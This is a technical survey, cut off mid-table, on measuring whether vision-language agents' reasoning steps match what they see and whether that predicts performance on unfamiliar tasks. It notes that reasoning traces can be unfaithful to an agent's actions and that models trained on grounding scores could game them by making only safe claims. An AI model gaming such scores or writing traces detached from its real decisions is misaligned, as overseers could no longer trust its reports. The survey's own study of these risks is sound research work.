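# Step-level visual grounding in long-horizon vision-language agents, and whether it predicts performance on unfamiliar tasks

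## What does it mean for an agent's step to be grounded in what it sees?

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes in images and text and produces text. A vision-language agent uses such a model to carry out a task. It receives a picture of the current situation, chooses an action, and then receives a new picture showing the result. The picture may be a screenshot of a web page, the view from a robot's camera or the road ahead of a car. Many agents also write a few sentences before each action about what they see and what they mean to do. Researchers have begun to compare those sentences with the image at each step to learn why agents fail. Some suspect that an agent whose steps are based on the image will also perform better in unfamiliar settings.

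The term "visual grounding" predates these agents and once had a narrower meaning. *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Models* (Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit, 2025) describes earlier work in which a model grounded a phrase by finding the image region that matched it, such as a book with three teddy bears on its cover. Agents that operate a graphical user interface (GUI agents) still need this skill, since one misplaced click can stall a whole task. But an agent's written reasoning, called its reasoning trace, also contains statements that its clicks don't test. A visual claim is a statement in the trace that the image can confirm or refute, such as "the Save button is greyed out". A step is grounded if its visual claims agree with what the agent could see at that moment.

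### The loop, and what makes a task long

*Say One Thing, Do Another?* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop for agents that operate phones. At step n, the agent has the user's instruction I, some record of the past H_n and the current screenshot o_n. It produces reasoning c_n and an action a_n, so the model is a probability distribution P(c_n, a_n | I, H_n, o_n). The phone responds to the action, and the next screenshot starts step n + 1. The whole sequence is called a trajectory. Agents differ most in H_n. Of the three systems in the study, one keeps no history, another keeps it as a dialogue, and the third compresses it. An agent without history has no basis for a claim about an earlier screen, even if the claim is true.

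Vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn images and instructions into the movements of a robot or vehicle, follow the same pattern. A driving model takes in camera frames and the car's recent motion, writes its reasoning, then outputs waypoints for the next few seconds.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) defines a long-horizon task as one that needs many steps. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab et al., 2026) also requires the steps to depend on one another, which rules out repetition and strings of unrelated errands. One of its 108 computer tasks is an expense claim. The agent has to find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through an email account and a bank's website, recover an employee's details from an old report, and respond to an email that arrives halfway through and changes the job. If the agent misreads a receipt early on, the error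 can carry through all the later steps unnoticed. Such tasks take a person a median of about 1.6 hours and took one strong model an average of 318 tool calls, compared with about two minutes and 30 steps in the benchmark's first version.

Some research labelled "long-horizon" doesn't fit this description. *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) includes questions about video clips averaging 8.5 seconds. For these questions, a step is a line of reasoning about the clip, and the model takes no action before it answers.

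### Four properties that come apart

People who call a step "grounded" may mean any of four things: the action landed where the agent aimed it, the agent's claims about the image were true, the step depended on the image, or the task was completed correctly. Some of these can be true without the others, as an invented example shows. An agent has to book a room on a hotel website for the night of 12 June, choosing the cheapest hotel listed and the rate with free cancellation.

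| Step | On the screen | What the agent writes and does | Landed where aimed | Claims true | Image drove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The date field shows 11 June | "The date is set to 11 June"; changes it to 12 June | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | The top hotel costs £94, the lowest price on the page | "The top hotel is cheapest at £84"; opens it | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3 | Two buttons: non-refundable above, free cancellation below | "Free cancellation is the lower button"; clicks the upper one | No | Yes | Yes |
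| 4 | A Continue button at the bottom right | "Continue is at the bottom right"; clicks there, as it would on any page | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5 | £94, 12 June and, in small print, "non-refundable" | "The total is £94 for 12 June"; confirms | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The agent ends up with the right hotel on the right night at the wrong rate. The false claim in step 2 did no harm, because £94 was still the lowest price and the agent would have opened another hotel if that one had been cheaper. The harm came from step 3, where the trace was correct but the agent clicked the wrong thing. Step 5 makes the mistake final but passes on every count, because the agent wrote nothing about the small print and a check of claims doesn't catch omissions.

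Real agents show most of these mismatches. Dong, Zhou and colleagues sorted the steps of phone agents by whether the reasoning pointed to the correct action and whether the agent took it. Some steps paired wrong reasoning with a correct action, but correct reasoning with a wrong action was more common. In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) separate perception steps, which report something from the image, from reasoning steps, which work on facts already stated. Only perception steps can be true or false to the image. The paper documents correct answers that follow from invented visual details, and accurate descriptions that lead to wrong answers through bad logic. In one of the video examples from Rahman and colleagues, the model correctly answers "Red" after wrongly claiming that a person who is just walking is crossing the street.

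Whether the image caused a step is harder to establish than the rest, because it depends on what the agent would have done with a different image, and a single run can't show that. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, using two models that zoom in on parts of a picture while they reason. When they replaced the zoomed-in crops with crops of the wrong region, accuracy on a test of fine visual detail hardly changed, so the models were making little use of what the crops showed.

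Measuring the outcome has problems too. A success rate alone doesn't show whether an agent failed because of a wrong plan or a wrong click. The scoring can also be wrong. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 trajectories that five benchmarks had scored as failures and judged 15.3% of those verdicts wrong, mostly because the automatic checker had rejected an acceptable result. They sampled only trajectories scored as failures, so the audit doesn't show how often failures are scored as successes. The booking above would be a failure scored as a success if the checker looked only for a reservation at that hotel on 12 June.

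### What the screen did not show

Suppose the last page had carried no small print, and the site disclosed the rate only in the confirmation email. The agent would have made the same booking, but it would be odd to call step 5 a failure to look. When two situations produce identical screens but call for different actions, no agent can get both right from the screen alone. *HalluClear* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore judges a GUI agent against the best that anyone could do with the same instruction, history and screenshot. In practice, it relies on human experts who see only what the agent saw. Grading against the page's underlying code or against hindsight would be stricter, but it would penalize the agent for lacking information it was never given.

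This rule determines whether an agent's claims about its view are grounded, but not whether the agent looked where it should have. XLANG Lab and collaborators send some of their agents an email in the middle of a task. An agent that never opens the inbox makes no false statement about its contents, so every one of its steps may be grounded even while it follows an outdated instruction. Over hundreds of steps, an agent's choice of where to look matters a great deal.

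### Does the trace explain the action?

Faithfulness is the degree to which the stated reasoning reflects what produced the action, which is separate from whether the reasoning is true. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish two kinds. An observer can judge behavioural faithfulness from recorded traces by checking whether the description fits the image, the justification follows from the description, and the action carries out the decision. Mechanistic faithfulness requires that changing the reasoning changes the action.

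They set this out for a driving model as a chain, o → z₁ → z₂ → z₃ → a, from the camera image through a scene description, a justification and a decision to the car's path. For the final link, mechanistic faithfulness demands

p(a | do(z₃ = z′), o, z₁, z₂) = p(a | z′),

where "do" means that an experimenter has overwritten the decision. If the model wrote "keep lane" and the experimenter changes it to "turn right", the car must plan a right turn, and the original image must have no side route by which to pull it back. Taken literally the condition is too strong for any working driver, since the shape of a right turn depends on where the kerb is and the words "turn right" do not contain that. It serves better as an ideal from which one can measure distance.

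The behavioural version replaces the experiment with five yes-or-no checks between pairs of stages, and a trace passes only if all five come out yes. Foutter and colleagues argue that a mechanistically faithful model must always pass, but that a model that passes may still have chosen its action by another route and written a trace that played no part in the choice. The second claim is sound and important, and it means that a trace can be grounded without being faithful. The first needs a proviso, because their proof assumes that each stage follows sensibly from the one before. A model that overlooks a fallen tree, writes "the road is clear" and drives on because of what it wrote is faithful to its reasoning but fails the check against the image, so its trace is faithful without being grounded.

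Driving models provide evidence that the two versions differ in practice. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) checked whether a model's planned path ended on the side, left or right, that its reasoning trace had committed to. On the same set of driving events, AutoVLA's path matched its trace in 66 of 74 scenes, while Alpamayo-1.5's matched in 71 of 155, no better than chance. (The measure is crude, since a small nudge to the left on a right-hand bend would probably count as a contradiction.) But when the researchers rewrote the traces, Alpamayo-1.5 responded consistently to changes in meaning, while AutoVLA reacted mostly to whether any proper text was present. An observer with only the recorded traces would therefore have misjudged which model's text influenced its driving.

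Researchers do not use the term "behavioural" consistently. Manalu and colleagues use it for tests that edit the trace or the image, while Rahman and colleagues use "behavioural faithfulness" for a set of methods that includes trace checks and edited images. The term is more useful when it covers only judgements made from observed traces, because this separates correlational evidence from experimental evidence.

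### Unfamiliar settings and the shortcut hypothesis

Test data are in-distribution when they resemble the model's training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when they differ in some specified way, such as by containing houses the agent has never navigated, new combinations of objects, or unfamiliar websites. The OOD drop is the in-distribution score minus the OOD score, and OOD retention is the OOD score divided by the in-distribution score. A model that scores 70 on in-distribution data and 60 on OOD data has a drop of 10 points and a retention of 60/70, or about 0.86.

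The size of the drop and the fraction of the score retained can point to different conclusions. In the results of Rahman and colleagues, the smallest model, CLIP-ViL, falls from 62.3 to 48.7 on the video questions and from 41.2 to 31.8 on TEACh, a set of household tasks in a simulator. The drop is much smaller on TEACh (9.4 points against 13.6), but the model retains a slightly smaller fraction of its score there (0.77 against 0.78). High retention is also not good in itself, because a model that guesses at random on both tests retains its full score.

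Grounding might predict performance on unfamiliar data because a model can succeed on familiar data without relying on what it sees. It may have learned that Continue buttons sit at the bottom right, or it may lean on language priors, which are expectations that come from text alone, such as that a banana is yellow. If the button moves or the banana is green, a model that relied on these shortcuts should fail, while one that used the image should not. Rahman and colleagues build their study on this idea, and Foutter and colleagues make a similar assumption about rare events on the road. If the idea is right, agents with better-grounded steps should lose less performance on unfamiliar data.

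Basing its steps on the image protects an agent from a habit that no longer works, but researchers can more easily measure whether the agent's claims are true. One such measure is the step grounding rate, the average share of a step's visual claims that a checker verifies. On familiar pages, a habit produces true claims because it fits those pages, so the agent scores well for a sentence it would have written without seeing the image, as in step 4 of the booking. A count of true claims on familiar data can therefore miss the shortcut that will fail later. It may still be a rough indicator if models that use the image tend to describe it better in general. But a more capable model might simply be better at both describing and adapting, with no causal link between them.

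### Why length matters

Small failure rates add up over a long task. If each step has a 0.95 probability of being grounded, independent of the others, the probability that all 20 steps in a task are grounded is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. At 0.99 per step, it is 0.82. Sinha and colleagues use the same formula for correct execution. By this formula, an agent needs about 99.8% reliability per step to have an even chance of completing 318 steps, the average length in *OSWorld 2.0*, without an error.

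The evidence is against the assumption that steps are independent. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a simple running sum and planted errors in the record of earlier turns. The more errors they planted, the worse the models did on later turns, though models that reason at length before answering were largely unaffected. The task involved no images, so it shows only that such dependence occurs. More directly, Rahman and colleagues report that the step grounding rate averages 71.2% in the first quarter of a task and 52.8% in the last.

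These departures change the estimate in opposite directions. When one error makes others more likely, errors cluster in certain runs and more runs have none. In the extreme case, 5% of runs are ungrounded at every step and the other 95% have no errors, so each step still has a 0.95 chance of being grounded. A decline in grounding over the run slightly lowers the chance of an error-free run. If that chance is 1.00 for each of the first ten steps and 0.90 for each of the next ten, the average is still 0.95, and 35% of runs are error-free.

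One ungrounded step also doesn't have to make a task fail. The misread price in the booking did no harm, and an agent that had read the small print in step 5 could have gone back and changed the rate. Current agents do little of this. In the tests by XLANG Lab and collaborators, they used less than 7% of their budget to find and repair their own errors.

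## How is each visual claim checked against the image?

The surest way to check a trace is to read it beside the images, but agents working through thousands of tasks produce more text than anyone will read, so researchers have automated the comparison. Rahman and colleagues parse each step and run object and action detectors on the video. Uppaal and colleagues use a second vision-language model, called a VLM judge, to check every sentence of the trace against the image. In *Faithful-First Reasoning, Planning, and Acting for Multimodal LLMs*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) extract the objects that a step mentions and search the image for them. These groups worked with photographs, diagrams, video or simulated rooms, and none checked the traces of an agent operating software.

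### Parsing the trace and running detectors

The pipeline of Rahman and colleagues first prompts the model to reason step by step, describing what it sees and when. The language parser spaCy then extracts the entities, actions, time references and spatial relations from each step. On 200 annotated steps, its precision was 91% and its recall was 84%. It therefore missed about one in six of the items it should have extracted, and claims it misses are not checked.

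Next, the software matches the time references to frames and checks those frames for what the step describes. For the step "the man opens the fridge and then picks up the cup", Faster R-CNN, a network that draws labelled boxes around objects, would have to find the man, the fridge and the cup. DeepSORT, which follows objects from frame to frame, would have to show that it is the same man throughout. SlowFast, which recognizes actions, would have to detect an opening action and then a picking-up action. The step is then labelled supported, unsupported or unverifiable.

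Agents that move also make claims about their own motion, such as "I turned left", which can't be checked against a single image. These claims appear in 12.5% of steps on the household tasks and 18.4% of steps on R2R, a benchmark of routes through indoor environments. The pipeline checks them against the log of the agent's position or the simulator's internal state, which resolves 78% of them. This technically breaks the rule of judging an agent by what it could see, but the difference is probably small for a turn the agent has just made.

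On average, 14.2% of steps are unverifiable. Abstract claims account for 42% of these, hidden objects for 31%, unclear references for 18% and complex relations for 9%.

Two annotators checked the labels on 120 steps and agreed with the pipeline on 86%, with a kappa of 0.79. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance as (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. These figures imply that c was about one third, as expected if the three labels were equally common in the sample. Unverifiable steps are much rarer in the full data, so the same 86% agreement would probably give a lower kappa there. The sample is also too small to show whether the pipeline's labels are harsher for some models than for others, since the study covers eight models and three benchmarks, and 120 steps spread evenly over them is only five per combination.

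### From labels to scores

If gᵢ is the share of verified claims in step i, the step grounding rate (SGR) over N steps is

SGR = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N.

The hallucination rate is the share of steps that contain at least one unsupported claim:

HR = (number of steps with an unsupported claim) / N.

Suppose a trace has three steps, and the checker verifies 3 of 3 claims in the first, 1 of 2 in the second and 0 of 1 in the third, and finds the rest unsupported. The shares of verified claims are 1, 0.5 and 0, so the SGR is their mean, 0.50. Two of the three steps contain an unsupported claim, so the hallucination rate is 0.67. Pooling the claims across steps would give 4 of 6 verified, or 0.67. The SGR is lower because it gives the single claim in step 3 as much weight as all three claims in step 1. Both scores also depend on how the model divides its trace into steps. If it had written the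 same content with the last two steps combined, the combined step would have 1 of 3 claims verified, the SGR would be 0.67 and the hallucination rate would be 0.50.

If every claim is either verified or unsupported, the hallucination rate can never be lower than 1 − SGR, because a step that loses any credit counts fully as a hallucination. The published hallucination rates are below this minimum for every model on every benchmark. GPT-4o, for example, has an SGR of 71.8% on the video questions, so its hallucination rate should be at least 28.2%, but the reported rate is 16.2%. Including the unverifiable steps in the hallucination rate's denominator would lower the minimum only to about 24%. Perhaps unverifiable claims inside a step reduce its SGR without counting as hallucinations, or perhaps the hallucination rate uses a single overall verdict per step, as a remark beside its formula suggests.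 Either way, readers should not treat the two figures as measurements of the same errors.

In two further tests of the SGR's range, traces made of random objects, relations and times scored 18.3%, and traces written by human experts for 25 examples scored 91.4%. If, as a rough approximation, all the random claims were false and all the experts' claims were true, a measured score would equal 0.183 + 0.731 × (the share of true claims). A measured 71.8% would then correspond to 73% true claims, and a measured 48.2% to 41%. If the pipeline also makes mistakes at the same rate for every model, those mistakes would shrink the differences between models but not create them. When Rahman and colleagues falsified real traces by swapping left and right, exchanging entities and reversing the order of events, GPT-4V's score fell from 68.3% to 29.4%, so the pipeline responds to content and not just to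 fluent prose.

The temporal consistency score (TCS) measures whether an agent's beliefs change when the scene does. Let bᵢ be the agent's description of the scene at step i. The score compares each description with the next one:

TCS = (1/(N − 1)) Σ sim(bᵢ, bᵢ₊₁) · jᵢ.

Here sim is the similarity of the two texts according to a language model, close to 1 when they mean nearly the same thing. The value jᵢ is 1 if the similarity is above 0.8 and the new frames still support the old belief, or if the similarity is 0.8 or less and the new frames contradict the old belief but support the new one. Otherwise it is 0.

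Because the formula multiplies by similarity, it penalizes agents for correctly reporting changes. An agent that looks at a closed door twice and correctly describes it in nearly the same words might have a similarity of 0.95, and so score 0.95. If the door opens and the agent correctly reports a man in the hallway beyond, the similarity and the score might both be 0.50. Any justified repetition scores above 0.8, the maximum for a justified change. An agent crossing ten rooms will therefore tend to score lower than one that stays in a single room. Averaging jᵢ alone would remove this bias.

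A second problem would remain. If an agent changes its description because it has noticed something new, and the old description is still true, the frames do not contradict the old belief and jᵢ is 0. Small changes of wording can also cause errors. "The chair is on my left" and "the chair is on my right" are probably similar enough to pass the 0.8 threshold, and if so, the formula treats a correct update as a failure to keep the old belief. (The threshold sorted 89% of 100 test pairs correctly.) In one of the paper's examples, an agent turns left, says that the chair is "now on my right" and scores 0 for an impossible claim. But a chair that was straight ahead does end up on the right after a left turn, so the verdict depends on where the chair was before.

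### Asking another model

The VLM judge of Uppaal and colleagues needs no parser and no detectors. It first describes the image, which is meant to fix its attention on the picture before it reads the trace. It then labels each sentence as perception or reasoning, and each perception sentence as faithful or unfaithful. "Solution A has 5 solute particles" is perception, for example, and "Since Solution A has more particles, the answer is A" is reasoning. The result is the Unfaithful Perception Rate (UPR):

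UPR = (unfaithful perception sentences) / (all perception sentences).

The researchers pool the sentences of a whole dataset, so a long trace counts for more than a short one. The SGR instead weights every step of a trace equally.

For the human validation, a small reasoning model called ThinkLite-VL answered 300 questions from university exams, school science and mathematics. Two of the researchers and several candidate judge models counted the perception sentences and the unfaithful sentences in each trace. The measure of agreement was the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two raters' counts rise and fall together perfectly. For perception sentences, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 0.93 and Qwen2.5-VL-72B 0.94. For unfaithful sentences they reached 0.69 and 0.66, where 0.6 was the threshold for acceptable agreement, and Claude 4 Sonnet fell to 0.56 on the school science questions. The judges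 were therefore good at identifying perception sentences but noticeably worse at identifying unfaithful ones.

Even those figures somewhat overstate how well the method works. The study compared error counts per trace, so a judge that flagged the wrong sentence would still agree with a person who flagged the right one. The version of the correlation it used also, in its usual form, ignores a constant difference between raters. A judge that found one extra error in every trace would therefore get the same correlation, although the human annotators found only 0.6 errors per trace on average. The validation is better support for comparing traces with each other than for the absolute value of the UPR.

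Uppaal and colleagues then used the check to repair traces. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reads the trace and flags the first unfaithful sentence, and the original model rewrites that sentence while looking at the image again. If the new version also fails, the model gets two more attempts, and then it continues its reasoning from there. Claude 4 Sonnet grades the final trace. The four models, all with 7 billion parameters and all descended from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, gave these results in percent:

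| Model | Test | UPR before | UPR after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkLite-VL | MMVP | 8.4 | 1.7 | 35.0 | 39.7 |
| OpenVLThinker | MMVP | 11.8 | 2.3 | 50.7 | 47.7 |
| Ocean-R1 | MMVP | 8.2 | 1.4 | 41.3 | 41.7 |
| MM-Eureka | MMVP | 6.9 | 3.1 | 30.7 | 37.3 |
| ThinkLite-VL | MMEvalPro | 13.4 | 4.8 | 78.7 | 82.8 |
| ThinkLite-VL | HallusionBench | 22.0 | 7.9 | 55.3 | 64.3 |

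Before any repairs, the model with the most unfaithful sentences on MMVP had the highest accuracy, and the model with the fewest had the lowest. But four models on 300 questions are too few to establish a trend.

The repairs lowered the UPR in all six rows and raised accuracy in five. The accuracy gains may not be due to better grounding alone, because a much stronger model had flagged the small model's errors. When Qwen2.5-VL-72B did the flagging instead, ThinkLite-VL's UPR on MMVP still fell by three quarters, from 8.4% to 2.1%, but its accuracy dropped from 35.0% to 32.0%.

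The models fixed 2,096 of the 5,532 flagged sentences on the first attempt and 3,315 within three. The other 2,217 (40%) still failed, and the procedure leaves the last attempt at each in the trace. The researchers suggest that the models lack the visual knowledge to do better. The detector may also have wrongly flagged some of these sentences.

Detectors that used less compute did poorly. One was a classifier trained on the model's internal activations from the first two sentences of traces. Its AUROC (a measure of how well it separates good sentences from bad) was about 10 points lower on later sentences, so a checker that works at the start of a long task may not work as well further in.

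### Searching for the objects

Li and colleagues call their checker FaithEvi. A small language model lists the objects that each step mentions, and two tools then look for each object in the image. The polling tool estimates the probability c_p that the object is anywhere in the picture. It combines CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and a small classifier trained on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present. The grounding tool, GroundingDINO, draws boxes where it finds the object and reports its highest confidence, c_g. FaithEvi combines the two as

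c = 0.7 c_p + 0.3 c_g.

An object scores 1 (present) if c is above 0.6, 0 (absent) if c is below 0.4, and c otherwise. The step score is the average of the object scores in that step, and the chain score is the average of the step scores.

If the polling score is 0.3 and the grounding score is 0.7, then c is 0.42, and so is the object's score. Polling is weighted heavily enough that an object with a polling score of 0.9 counts as present even when GroundingDINO finds nothing, since c is 0.63. If the polling score is 0.1, the object counts as absent even with a grounding score of 1, since c is 0.37.

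Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, asked to think step by step, had average chain scores of 48.2% (Qwen2.5-VL), 46.6% (InternVL3) and 45.7% (LLaVA-OneVision-1.5) over four benchmarks. Taken literally, these scores mean that about half the objects the models mentioned weren't in the image. That is hard to reconcile with the results of Uppaal and colleagues, even allowing for different questions. Their models descend from the same Qwen model, but only 7% to 22% of the sentences they wrote were unfaithful.

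What FaithEvi counts as an object may be part of the explanation. In the human validation, 25 annotators judged whether the extracted objects occurred in the text, and confirmed 99.42% of them. But the sample page that Li and colleagues reproduce from the study lists "modern pop culture" and "artistic innovation" as objects, next to "dachshund". An annotator can correctly confirm that both phrases are in the text, even though no detector will find either in a photograph. Li and colleagues did not run a large human check of the step or chain scores, so the size of this error is unknown.

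FaithAct, the companion method, uses the same tools to improve the trace. The model writes a complete trace, the tools check every object in it, and the model then rewrites the trace under an instruction to use only objects that the tools found. The published algorithm makes this one revision at the end, although the paper describes checking each step before admitting it. Average chain scores rose to 58.9% for Qwen2.5-VL, 56.9% for InternVL3 and 51.7% for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5. On RealWorldQA, a test with everyday photographs, accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.5% for Qwen2.5-VL and changed by less than half a point for the other two. Qwen2.5-VL took about 14 seconds per answer on that test, up from under 5.

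The higher chain scores are difficult to interpret because the model had already received results from the tools that graded the traces, showing which objects would pass. A model can also raise its score by dropping claims. Li and colleagues offer a proof that FaithAct scores at least as well as a rival method. One step is that removing a low-scoring claim can't reduce the average. Qwen2.5-VL's largest gain, 13 points, came on MMHal, where its traces shrank from an average of 200 tokens to 113. Shorter traces can't explain all of its gains, though, since it gained 12 points on POPE and 9 on RealWorldQA without writing less.

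Qwen2.5-VL gained more in later steps, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that checking helps most when reasoning runs long. That would fit Rahman and colleagues' observation that grounding declines over the course of a task. However, the comparison shows only the gap between the two versions of the model, not whether either version held steady. Late steps also come only from long traces, which may differ from short ones in other ways.

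### Where the checks disagree

The methods can give different verdicts on the same sentence. Imagine a photograph of a street with a black bicycle, two cars and a lit bulb over a doorway, and no dog. If each tool works as its designers describe, the results should look roughly like this:

| Sentence in the trace | True? | Detector pipeline | VLM judge | FaithEvi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The bicycle is yellow" | No | Unclear, since object detectors do not normally report colour | Unfaithful | Full credit, because there is a bicycle |
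| "There is no dog" | Yes | Unclear, since the paper gives no rule for denials | Faithful | No credit, because there is no dog |
| "The bulb over the door is lit" | Yes | Unverifiable, because the detector has no label for bulbs | Faithful | Full credit if the tools find a bulb and a door |
| "It is probably a weekday" | Unknown | Unverifiable | Reasoning, so not counted | No object to look for |

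The bicycle example comes from Li and colleagues, whose paper opens with a model that describes a black bicycle as yellow and reports no visible cars when there are two. FaithEvi would detect a bicycle and cars and give both statements full credit. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their tools check only whether objects exist, and propose adding checks for attributes and relations.

The detector pipeline's main weakness is its limited vocabulary. Its object detector recognizes the 80 categories of COCO, a standard image collection, and its action recognizer recognizes 400 actions. According to Rahman and colleagues, this covers most of what the traces mention, and anything else counts as unverifiable. But the four reasons they give for unverifiable steps account for 100% of those steps, and a missing label is not one of them. If the detector sometimes treats an unknown object as absent,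 a model's score drops when it mentions doors or stairs, which come up constantly in indoor navigation but are not COCO categories. GroundingDINO accepts any phrase and a VLM judge has no fixed vocabulary, but only the judge could do much to check a claim like "the Save button is greyed out".

Methods differ in how they treat unverifiable claims, and each approach has a drawback. Rahman and colleagues leave them out. For a model that scores 70% on the remaining steps, counting the excluded 14.2% as failures would lower the SGR to 60%. The ranking of the models hardly changes under the alternative rules (a rank correlation of 0.98), which suggests that the models all make such claims about equally often. Leaving them out still favors an agent that guesses, because the pipeline drops a claim like "There is a chair behind the door" whether the agent remembers the chair from an earlier frame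 or made it up. Uppaal and colleagues have no label for unverifiable claims, so their judge must classify such a sentence as faithful, unfaithful or reasoning. FaithEvi gives partial credit when its tools return uncertain results, but that uncertainty may come from a blurred image and has little to do with whether the agent had grounds for its claim.

All of these scores also reward an agent for choosing safe claims. If the model in the three-step trace above had left out its false claims, step 2 would have 1 of 1 claims verified, step 3 would have nothing to check, and the SGR would rise from 0.50 to 1.00, although the agent had seen no more than before. Adding obvious remarks about the picture also improves a score. One unfaithful sentence among four perception sentences gives a UPR of 25%, and four more sentences of this kind would halve it. Rahman and colleagues tested a version in which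 models state only their beliefs, without explanations, and got nearly the same ranking, which is good evidence that wordy explanations don't improve a model's rank. Their test doesn't show what happens when a model learns to stick to safe claims, which is a real risk once developers train models on such a score. Publishing the number of checked claims next to the score would make this easier to spot.

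Finally, a checker may make the same mistakes as the model it checks. If a model gets one claim in ten wrong and the checker repeats half of those mistakes, the measured error rate is 5%, half the true rate. The detectors of Rahman and colleagues are probably the least prone to this, because they work quite differently from the models they grade. Uppaal and colleagues used a Claude model to grade descendants of a Qwen model, which also helps. But in their repair experiment, one Claude model chose the sentences to rewrite and another graded the outcome, so a false sentence that both accepted would stay in the trace uncounted.

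Using several judges does not help much if they are all the same model. In *A Nash Equilibrium Framework for Training-Free Multimodal Step Verification*, Sinha, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026) use three judges to score each proposed step for visual support, logic and relevance. Their method accepts a step only if the scores are high and close together, because it treats disagreement as a warning sign. Accuracy improved on all six benchmarks, by between 2.4 and 22.2 points. But all three judges, and the model that writes the steps, are Qwen2.5-VL-7B with different prompts, and only one judge is assigned to compare the step with the image. If the model misreads a price when writing a step, that judge may well misread it the same way, and the error need not affect the scores for logic and relevance.

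## How is grounding scored in agents that operate screens?

Researchers usually score agents that operate screens in two ways. Click accuracy measures whether an agent can find a given element in a single screenshot, and task success measures whether the computer ends up in the right state. Neither covers what the agent claims to see along the way. Two sets of tests from 2026 are meant to address this. HalluClear grades individual steps, and EVIDENT traces an agent's final answer back to the screens it visited.

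### What click accuracy and task success miss

In a click test, the model receives a screenshot and an instruction, and passes if the point it picks is on the right element. Jin and colleagues ran several open agents on two such tests. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, an agent from ByteDance, scored 86.6% on ScreenSpot-V2, which covers phones, desktops and websites, but 43.8% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which uses very high-resolution screens of specialized software.

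These tests don't measure whether an agent clicks when it should. Jin and colleagues also gave UI-TARS-1.5-7B recorded phone tasks with a written instruction for every step. Its clicks were 90.5% accurate, but it chose the right type of action (such as clicking, typing or scrolling) in only 73.9% of steps and got 66.9% of steps fully right.

Training a model to locate things may not make its descriptions more accurate. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit cite research that found no causal link between this training and models inventing fewer objects in image captions and answers to visual questions.

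Task success is checked only at the end of a run. In the original OSWorld benchmark, a script inspects the virtual machine after the agent stops and returns a score (*Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, 2026). *OSWorld 2.0* averages 27.25 checkpoints per task, but these also apply to the final state. Ordinary programs evaluate most checkpoints, and model judgements contribute 11.5% of the total score.

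The benchmark has two headline figures. If sᵢ is the share of the credit that an agent earns on task i, *RSIAgent* (2026) gives them for N tasks as

Partial score = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

Full completion = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N.

An agent that earns 1, 0.9, 0.5 and 0 on four tasks has a partial score of 60% and a full-completion score of 25%.

When the benchmark came out in June 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. Steel.dev, a site that tracks results, has since listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 27.3% full completion and a 62.7% partial score, based on a run by Snorkel AI, which helped create the benchmark. By these figures, GPT-5.6 Sol earned about 49% of the credit on the tasks it failed to complete ((62.7 − 27.3) / (100 − 27.3) ≈ 0.49).

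Partial scores and full-completion scores are not comparable, and published results often give only one. Anthropic reports a partial score of 66.1% for Claude Fable 5, while the chart published by the research institute Epoch AI shows full completion. Comparing that 66.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol's full-completion score of 27.3% gives a gap of 39 points, but the two models' partial scores differ by only about 3 points. The tasks can differ too, since some results, including those in *RSIAgent*, cover only the 82 of 108 tasks that run offline. Many recent figures come from the developers, and Yutori noted in its *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) on 3 September that the official leaderboard had not changed since 25 June.

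Neither score depends on how the agent arrived at its result. If a checkpoint requires the right amount on an expense claim, an agent that guesses the amount correctly passes, just like one that reads it from the receipt. A loose checkpoint can also reward the wrong result. For example, XLANG Lab and collaborators note that if a task asks for the shortest walking route, a script that checks only the waypoints would accept a driving route. They audit their tasks for such loopholes. Snorkel AI's *Computer Use* describes a safety audit that runs eight checks on each trajectory, but the audit's results don't count towards either score.

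### HalluClear: judging one step at a time

HalluClear, the test suite by Jin and colleagues, turns the rule from the first section, that an agent should be judged only on the information it had, into a formula. Let s̃ be that information (instruction, history and screenshot) and a* the best action given s̃. An action a is hallucinated if

π(a | s̃) > π(a* | s̃) and Q(s̃, a*) − Q(s̃, a) > δ.

Here π is the probability that the agent assigns to an action. Q is the expected final reward if the agent takes that action and afterwards does as well as its information allows. The tolerance δ is how much worse than the best action a choice can be without counting as a hallucination. In the hotel booking from the first section, suppose that clicking the free-cancellation button gives a 0.9 chance of completing the task correctly, clicking the non-refundable button gives 0.2, and δ is 0.1. An agent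 that prefers the non-refundable button hallucinates, because the difference of 0.7 exceeds the tolerance.

This definition concerns actions, so it gives different results from a check of visual claims. The agent that misread £94 as £84 would pass because opening that hotel was still the right action, but the agent that confirmed the booking without noticing "non-refundable" in the small print would fail, even though it wrote nothing false. HalluClear can therefore catch an omission that a claim checker would miss, but it passes false claims that do no harm at that step.

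Nobody can calculate Q for a real phone or website, so in practice Jin and colleagues classify failures by type. They studied the mistakes of three agents on recorded phone tasks and arrived at four types of perception error and four types of reasoning error:

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception: screenshot state | The agent misreads the state of the whole screen | It starts to act while a news feed is still loading |
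| Perception: element existence | It sees an element that isn't there | It taps a "back arrow" in an empty corner |
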